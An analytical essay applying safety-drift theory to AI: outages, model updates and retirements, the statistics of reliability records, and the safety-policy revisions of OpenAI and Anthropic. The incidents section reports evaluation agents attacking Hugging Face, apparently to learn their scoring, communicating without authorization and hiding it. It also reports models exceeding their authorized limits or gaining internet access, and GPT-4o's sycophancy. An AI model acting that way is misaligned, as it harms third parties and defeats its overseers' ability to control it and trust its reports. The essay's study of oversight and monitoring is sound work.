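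Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong access settings, and that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It added that no customer had inquired about the interruption. The two accounts are compatible. According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer in charge, which were broader than intended, so the change did not trigger the usual approval by several people. If so, the interruption required both the faulty setting and the delegation to Kiro. Amazon's emphasis on the user resembles the investigations Dekker criticizes, in which investigators stop once they have a person to name. But Amazon's remedy went beyond the individual user, since it now requires a second person to review access to production systems.

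In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week, one lasting about six hours (Wharton, *Governing AI Agents*). A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The note's list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

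Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of these outages and that it had introduced the sign-off rule reported in Ars Technica's headline. It confirmed that AI was involved in one incident, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. This is the only link between AI and the March outages that both sides accept, and it looks more like the lawyers' misplaced trust in ChatGPT than an agent out of control.

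Amazon has also said that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon has released no data that would let anyone check this. Amazon would have to publish the number of incidents per change, with and without AI, for changes of similar size and importance. A list of incidents would not be enough, just as accident reports alone cannot show whether longer maintenance intervals are dangerous.

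### Months instead of decades

Delegation in software has moved much faster than the maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines.

| Change | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's greasing interval | 700 hours | About 2,550 hours | 136 months |
| Longest Claude Code turns | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | About 3 months |
| AI-written pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied | Few | About 90% | About 10 months |

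At these rates, the greasing interval doubled about every six years and the length of the longest turns about every four months, although the turns did not keep growing. The greasing interval grew over 32 years, starting from a recommendation made in 1964. The comparison is inexact because a committee approved each greasing interval, whereas the length of a turn results from thousands of separate choices by users.

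Because delegation to coding agents has grown quickly, developers who let an agent run unattended today can remember reading every line themselves, and their company's records show exactly how much review has declined. They can still compare current practice with the original standard. This was harder at Alaska Airlines, where by 1996 the people who approved the last extension were three decades away from the reasoning behind the original interval. Engineers can also find many software errors within hours and undo them, which they cannot do with a worn thread inside an aircraft's tail.

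Rapid change is a disadvantage when errors are slow to appear. Alaska changed its greasing interval every 27 months on average, and from 1988 its mechanics measured the wear on each aircraft about every 26 to 30 months. If anyone had compared these measurements, the airline could have seen roughly one per aircraft between one change and the next. A security hole or a badly structured program may take a year or more to cause trouble. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI went from writing few of the changes to writing most of them in less time than that, so any such faults could have spread through most of the new code before the first one caused trouble. A yearly auditor would have found at most one new greasing interval at Alaska since the previous visit, but at the software company, between April 2025 and April 2026, would have found a different author for most of the code and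 a different reviewer.

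## AI models that change after an organization adopts them

A software company can decide how much code AI writes and who reviews it, but it usually has less control over the model itself. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it. A safety margin can then shrink even though the company's staff follow the same procedure as before. Similarly, Alaska Airlines' wear checks moved further apart in flight hours when its aircraft began to fly more.

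### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

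OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This is the kind of non-linear interaction Dekker describes, although OpenAI had also tested the combined model.

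The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Like Boisjoly on the night before Challenger's launch, they could not quantify their concern. OpenAI released the model because of the trial results.

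The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used to train the updated model. A model that learns to please users by flattering them will probably get good ratings in such a trial.

OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users noticed anyway and posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating it, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the model's earlier version, which took about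 24 hours. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but within days OpenAI published a longer one, in which it promised to test for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, and announce even subtle updates.

A single bad release that the supplier withdraws within days is not drift. But the fault was discovered quickly because anyone can recognize flattery in an ordinary conversation. Few users would notice if a model that summarizes insurance claims began to omit an important fact once in 200 summaries instead of once in 1,000.

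### Faults around the model

A model's answers can also get worse when the supplier has not retrained it. Anthropic has described two such episodes, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers March and April 2026.

| Start | Cause | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 to 18 September |
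| 25 August 2025 | A wrong server setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| 25–26 August 2025 | New code for choosing words exposed a compiler fault | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | 4 to 12 September |
| 4 March 2026 | A lower default for how long Claude Code reasons | Less capable answers | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April |
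| 16 April 2026 | An instruction to keep answers short | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

The first fault initially misrouted 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Some customers therefore had long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their contradictory complaints made the cause harder to find. Google's cloud service, which offered the same model, misrouted fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests.

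The third fault appeared in August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They believed they had fixed the cause of that error, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems of 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the causes.

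The bug of March 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and many employees were not using the same build as the public. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline by analysing 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match it. An organization that keeps such logs can detect a change that the supplier's tests have missed.

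### What an organization can see, refuse or delay

| Change | Can the organization see it? | Can it refuse or delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Only through its own tests or logs | Yes, if the supplier offers a fixed version |
| Announced replacement | Yes | Usually, until the old version retires |
| Forced retirement | Yes, normally weeks or months ahead | It can wait until the date but cannot refuse |
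| Changed safeguards or settings | Sometimes | Only if the supplier leaves it a choice |

Using a fixed version of a model is the main protection against silent updates. Developers who connect their own software to a model usually name the version they want. Some names used to be aliases, which Anthropic typically switched to the newest version within a week of its release. Anthropic advised customers to use exact version names for real work. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, even a name without a date refers to one fixed model.

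That guarantee covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its configuration. Anthropic can still change the system that routes requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the code that selects each word. It warns that such changes can occasionally cause "minor differences". Two of the three faults of 2025 arose in the routing and word-selection code, so staying on one version would not have protected customers from them.

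Suppliers also withdraw settings. Customers could once adjust Claude's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. A low value makes it easier to compare two versions. Anthropic's newest models reject any value but the default, and the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 removed the setting for every model. By contrast, users could undo the lower reasoning default of March 2026. Anthropic had announced the change on screen and kept adding reminders, but most people stayed with the lower default.

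Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lets customers move to each new default version automatically, move only when their current version retires, or opt out of upgrades. If they opt out, their application stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default and lets customers switch back until the old version retires.

All three suppliers eventually force a change. Their minimum notice periods differ widely.

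| Supplier | Ordinary models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | 6 months | 3 months for specialized models, about 2 weeks for some previews, less for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic (December 2026) | 60 days | None listed |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | 60 days, with a date set 18 months ahead at launch | 30 days for previews, less in a security emergency |

These promises can change too. In August 2025 Anthropic still generally promised six months' notice, but by October it had cut this to 60 days. It had given only about two months for its first models in 2024, so the notice period shows no steady trend. But a customer who in August 2025 had planned on four months of testing could no longer count on having that long. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, and it listed no reason for departing from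 its usual six.

Microsoft does not extend retirement dates. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a model from the next generation. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 for standard deployments, so customers who wanted to test it before the move had to use another deployment type. Microsoft names a replacement only three to four months before a retirement. It says a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one by the time customers need it.

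### What the old record is worth

Suppose staff have checked 3,000 of a model's answers on one task and found no failures. By the rule of three, introduced with the shuttle's 24 safe flights, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The supplier then updates the model, and staff check 30 answers from the new version and find no failures. If the earlier checks no longer apply, staff can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/30, or 10 per cent. That limit is 100 times higher, although the model may be just as reliable as before.

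At ten checks a day, building a new record of 3,000 checks takes 300 days. Anthropic dated Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 September 2025 and retired it on 30 November 2026, 14 months later. An organization that adopted it on the first day would have had the full record for only about four months before the model was retired.

Throwing away the whole record is usually too strict, since most updates leave much of a model's behaviour alone. One way to allow for this is to count each old check as a fraction w of a new one, so that the limit becomes

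3 / (30 + 3,000 × w)

| Value of an old check (w) | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Even a small w helps a great deal, but it may not be safe to assume one, because early evidence suggests that the right value varies sharply between tasks. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions.

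| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.1% correct |
| Writing code that runs exactly as given | 52.0% of answers | 10.0% of answers |
| Questions that require combining several facts | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Sensitive questions, such as how to profit from crime | 21.0% answered | 5.0% answered |

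A user's record of how GPT-4 performed on medical questions would still have been largely applicable in June, unlike a record of its performance on code. The change in the last row may simply reflect better safeguards. GPT-4 answered 23.4 per cent of opinion-survey questions in June, down from 97.6 per cent, so a researcher who used it to answer surveys would have lost most of the answers.

The result for prime numbers is disputed. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized an early version of the study that had tested only primes. It argued that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and was equally bad at the task both times. Chen and colleagues later tested equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a drop in accuracy, with the March version getting about 70 per cent of the composites right. The disagreement probably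 comes from which composites were tested, because the critics had excluded those with small factors, which are the easiest to recognize.

The critics also pointed out that the June version had added text around its code, which stopped the code from running directly but did not make it wrong. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that nobody had shown that it had become less capable. This distinction matters for judging OpenAI, but much less for a company whose software fails when it receives anything other than bare code.

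An organization can measure what carries over to the new version by keeping the 3,000 inputs with their checked answers and running the inputs through it. If the answers are yes or no, or one of a few categories, a computer can compare the old and new answers within hours, and staff need to check only those that differ. If none of the new answers is wrong, the new version has also handled 3,000 inputs without an error, and the limit returns to 0.1 per cent, provided the old cases still resemble current work. Free-text answers take longer because people have to judge whether different wording means the same thing.

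The same method can reveal silent changes. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, each independently of the others, a daily run of 100 stored cases has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The chance of noticing is lower, since a misrouted request may still get a correct answer. At Anthropic the errors also clustered by user, so many customers would have seen none.

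### The risks of keeping an old version

Updates also repair faults, so an organization that refuses them goes without the repairs. The hospitals that stayed with Epic's original sepsis model kept a less accurate model than the updated one. After the Claude Code bug of March 2026, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single test by a company that sells both models, but it shows how a customer that did not update its AI reviewer could keep missing errors that a newer one would catch.

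Users had not approved OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but waiting for their approval would have prolonged the harm. The version OpenAI restored was not free of sycophancy either. When OpenAI later moved to retire GPT-4o, some users campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* describes one critic's argument that the model was especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign was evidence of how strongly it influenced people. Users can have better reasons for attachment to a model, including a workflow that took months to tune, but their preference for an old version does not show that it is safe.

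A frozen model may also get less support. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that models it had marked for retirement were likely to be less reliable than its active ones. An organization can avoid forced retirement by running a model with published weights on its own computers, but then it has to find and fix faults itself. Even if the model stays the same, the conditions it is used in change as new laws take effect and attackers learn which instructions it will follow.

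An organization also needs evidence that a promised repair works. Suppose the old version fails in 2 per cent of uses and the supplier says the new one is better. If the new version were no better, it would still complete 30 uses without a failure about 55 per cent of the time (0.98³⁰). The organization needs about 150 uses without a failure to show, at the usual 95 per cent level, that the new version fails less often. It can run this test by giving the new version a small share of the work while the old one does the rest, provided the supplier keeps both available for long enough.

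## Safety rules and incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company that builds on a supplier's model depends on the tests the supplier ran before releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have internal safety policies that set out which dangers staff must test for and what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous. Both companies first published these policies in 2023, and each can rewrite its own. In Dekker's terms, the policies are part of the protective structure, so they may drift along with the work they are meant to control.

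OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both began as sets of thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, staff test models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A group of senior safety staff reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision to the company's leaders. Anthropic's policy went further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

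### Barkett and colleagues' argument

Barkett and colleagues argue that these policies may protect less than they appear to, because a laboratory can complete every step in them and still drift. They find that AI companies share the conditions that sustained normalization at NASA. Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release. Each release that passes without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model. Safety researchers may document a problem without having the authority to stop a launch. Outsiders also find it increasingly hard to check the companies' work, since people mostly learn how to evaluate the most advanced models by building them.

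Barkett and colleagues' third historical case, besides Challenger and the 737 MAX, is the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators had got used to handling small faults informally, because they could not treat every one as a crisis. When a relief valve stuck open, they could not work out what was happening inside the reactor because the indicators contradicted each other. Barkett and colleagues conclude that people who cannot see into a system improvise, and that improvisation then becomes normal practice. They expect AI models, which are harder to inspect than a reactor, to make this worse.

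They concede that their evidence, such as resignations by safety researchers and changes to company policies, also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that AI developers know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but argue that this awareness does not help if the organization stays the same.

The second concession is more damaging than they acknowledge, because normalization requires people to believe sincerely that a practice is safe. Many employees of AI companies don't believe this about their work. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, who had joined 1,385 others in asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading laboratories. Her colleague Mikita Balesni put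 the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10 per cent. People who hold such views and keep working are more like the quants who used the Gaussian copula without believing in it than the engineers who came to accept burnt O-rings.

### A test for learning and normalization

Barkett and colleagues propose using the public record of policy changes to determine whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and sharpen or strengthen its thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, become more permissive, and give the company more room to adjust to its rivals.

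Timing alone makes this a weak test, because competitive events in AI are so common. Suppose that important ones happen at random, twice a month on average. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given date is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86

so five unrelated revisions would all follow a competitive event about 48 per cent of the time (0.86⁵). If serious safety news arrives only once every six months, the equivalent chance for a single revision is about 15 per cent. A revision that closely follows safety news is therefore better evidence of a connection than one that follows a rival's product launch. The direction of the change and the company's stated reason matter more than the date in either case.

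| Revision | Change | Stated reason | Safety news before it | Competitive event near it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Took persuasion out of the framework, added reports on safeguards, and let OpenAI adjust its requirements to a rival's release | Lessons from its own tests and outside experts | Reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing | Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier |
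| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard has to cover | None beyond calling the change minor | None cited | Its own release of Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause, added regular risk reports and published safety goals | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace | Growing difficulty in ruling out one of its own thresholds | $30 billion in new funding, and rivals' rapid progress |
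| OpenAI, August to September 2026 | Began rewriting the framework, and called for a documented safety argument before the largest training runs continue | Models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 | The attack on Hugging Face and a new model's cyber abilities | Preparations for a stock market listing |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Gave four outside organizations access to assess its models | Public reporting by outsiders shows how laboratories manage risk | A second security incident in September | Anthropic's earlier promise of similar access |

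OpenAI's revision of April 2025 made its rules stricter in some ways and looser in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that it came shortly after the reports of shorter testing. The revision added a requirement for reports on safeguards, but Fortune (2025) described criticism of the clause about rivals, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions do limit the company, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", so both companies now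 had rules that refer to their rivals, as Barkett and colleagues would predict.

### The dropped pledge

Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) attributes the argument to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and mentions the new funding.

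The argument has some force, because a careful company that pauses may lose customers and influence over safety standards while the risk from its rivals stays the same. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses. Rasmussen's model describes this situation, in which each company moves towards the boundary of safe performance as it moves away from economic failure. The argument also depends on how long a pause would last. Two weeks would hardly remove a leading company from the market, but Anthropic's original pledge put no time limit on a pause.

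Anthropic's findings about its own models pointed towards more caution. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already chosen to publish such a report for Opus 4.6 without waiting for a clear answer on whether the model had crossed the threshold. The new policy extended regular risk reports to all its released models, but removed the automatic consequence if the evidence was bad.

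By the test, the February revision counts as a response to competition but not as drift. Anthropic made one large change, announced it and explained it, whereas Dekker's theory is about changes that seem too small to need an explanation.

The next revisions were mostly small, and some were stricter. In early April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. At the end of the month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints part of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This change strengthened oversight, but Anthropic gives no incident or competitive event as the reason for it, so Barkett and colleagues' test cannot classify it.

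### A testing interval that doubled

The best example of decrementalism in these policies is Anthropic's extension of its testing interval. The first version of its policy required dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished the latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the delay had allowed better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones.

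That reason is sensible, like Alaska Airlines' reasons for greasing less often, and it has the same weakness. The company judged the new interval by its recent experience of keeping to the old one, when nothing had gone wrong, rather than by how much a model can change between tests. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months. It then grows about 1.7-fold between tests three months apart (2^(3/4)) and about 2.8-fold between tests six months apart (2^(6/4)). If progress speeds up, the same six months cover more change, just as Alaska's 30 months between wear checks covered more flying as its planes flew more each year.

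In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It also could not show that one set of tests left the safety buffer its policy required, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. It began tracking the first problem systematically and rewrote the policy to acknowledge the second. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Few companies publish a list of their own shortfalls, and without this one outsiders could not have compared Anthropic's practice with its rules. In two cases where the practice and the rule differed, however, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule.

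### The incidents and pauses of 2026

While OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

| 2026 | Event | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Contained the agents and later opened internal records to outside investigators |
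| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra, a coming model, had Critical cyber abilities | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Announced a slowdown | Had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, the first model at that level | Began a limited release two days later with stronger safeguards |
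| 16 September | Disclosed six more incidents | Introduced a new internal process for reporting them |
| 20 September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | News that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests | Shelved the model's planned October release |

OpenAI let two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the July attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents also communicated without authorization and tried to hide what they had done.

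The pauses cost OpenAI money and delayed its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new safeguards came at "great cost", and that experts put the computing bill for investigating the attack alone at $4 million to $15 million. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. While it was in force, this rule was close to the pledge that Anthropic had dropped in February.

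After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions. The incidents went back to April and involved three outside organizations, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It paused even though it had earlier dropped the pledge, but several weeks of partial pauses are much easier to accept than an indefinite stop. Both companies looked for further cases only after another organization had reported the first, and Anthropic's incidents had gone unreported for up to three months.

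Other decisions at OpenAI are harder to interpret, because the company and its critics disagree about the facts. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* repeats a Financial Times report that the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. This reportedly happened weeks after the attack and ahead of a planned stock market listing, and senior staff in separate teams took over the team's areas. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists. The company's head of safety had also left.

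At the start of October OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, another safety researcher. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

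Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Other employees have to decide how freely to talk to outside investigators without knowing what their colleagues did wrong. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections and answer them in writing. A written explanation of the firings would have been similarly useful because it would have shown the remaining staff where the limit was.

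### Whether the pauses count against drift

The pauses are good evidence against one version of the theory, because drift requires people not to recognize the danger, and OpenAI recognized it, stopped profitable work and explained why. The rules also worked roughly as written. The April 2025 framework required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and in August 2026 OpenAI applied that requirement before it was sure Astra had reached that level. NASA's managers, by contrast, treated the lack of proof of danger as a reason to go ahead on the night before Challenger's launch.

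OpenAI's monitoring also seems to have improved between the two main incidents. Hugging Face made the July attack public, but a second AI model that OpenAI uses to monitor its training runs detected the September problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off live internet access for its most advanced models in training.

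However, a pause by itself does not restore a safety margin. In Rasmussen's model, if an organization is drifting towards the boundary at a steady rate, an 11-day pause delays its arrival by 11 days. The organization gains more only if it uses the time to move the work away from the boundary or to slow the drift afterwards.

ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI made changes of this kind. The company rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation and created a central "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Staff must get a safety justification approved before running a model as an agent. If the Control Room fails, it blocks requests to the models. This is a safer default than the one in Uber's test cars, which relied on a single operator when everything else failed. But 35 seconds is a long time for software. The coding agent that reportedly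 deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes would have deleted some 14,000 in that time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The timing of the pauses also fits Heimann's "cycle of failure", in which caution rises after an accident and fades during a quiet period. Every large tightening of safety measures at OpenAI in 2026 came within weeks of an incident or an alarming test result. This counts as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test, but the small simulation of drift produces the same pattern in the years after an accident. Only the period that follows can show which explanation is right. OpenAI will have learned if it keeps the isolation and the safety justifications through a year without incidents while its rivals release new models. The pauses will have been one phase of a longer drift if managers start to grant exceptions because nothing has happened.

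One early sign to watch is how OpenAI uses the "Critical" rating. In December 2025, the company was planning as though its new models could reach the High level (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). In September 2026 it rated a model Critical for the first time, and on 5 November it released another, GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of approved customers (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, and limiting access is a real safeguard. But in about two months, OpenAI gave two products a rating that it had never used before and that it defines by "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". NASA did something similar when it moved the booster joint into a stricter category and then signed a waiver so that flights could continue.

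The July attack itself shows little sign of drift. Drift would mean that OpenAI had gradually relaxed a stricter standard for isolating agents, and no public evidence shows that it did. The company concluded afterwards that its safety assumptions had been too weak for models that had improved so quickly. By that account, its precautions stayed roughly the same while the models became more capable, so the safety margin shrank without anyone deciding to reduce it.

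OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, addresses this problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write similar documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

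### Whether outside auditors would be independent

According to GovAI, AI companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices match the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Lawmakers sensibly borrowed from the developers, since hardly anyone else had written such rules, but this means that a company that relaxes its own framework may also lower the standard that the law enforces.

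In the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI cited the accord when it named its first four outside assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors work inside the company for a limited time, each on an agreed question.

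| Assessor | Question | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material from the reports |
| METR | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough? | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
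| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings show during training? | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors are more independent than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA, because they work for outside organizations and most can publish unfavourable findings. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

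OpenAI still chose the assessors, agreed on the questions with them and controls their access. An assessor that wants another contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody pressures it. Barkett and colleagues recommend instead that evaluators get their funding elsewhere and not depend on the developer's permission. They suggest a body like the NTSB, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. METR's investigation of the July attack came fairly close to this, but it happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

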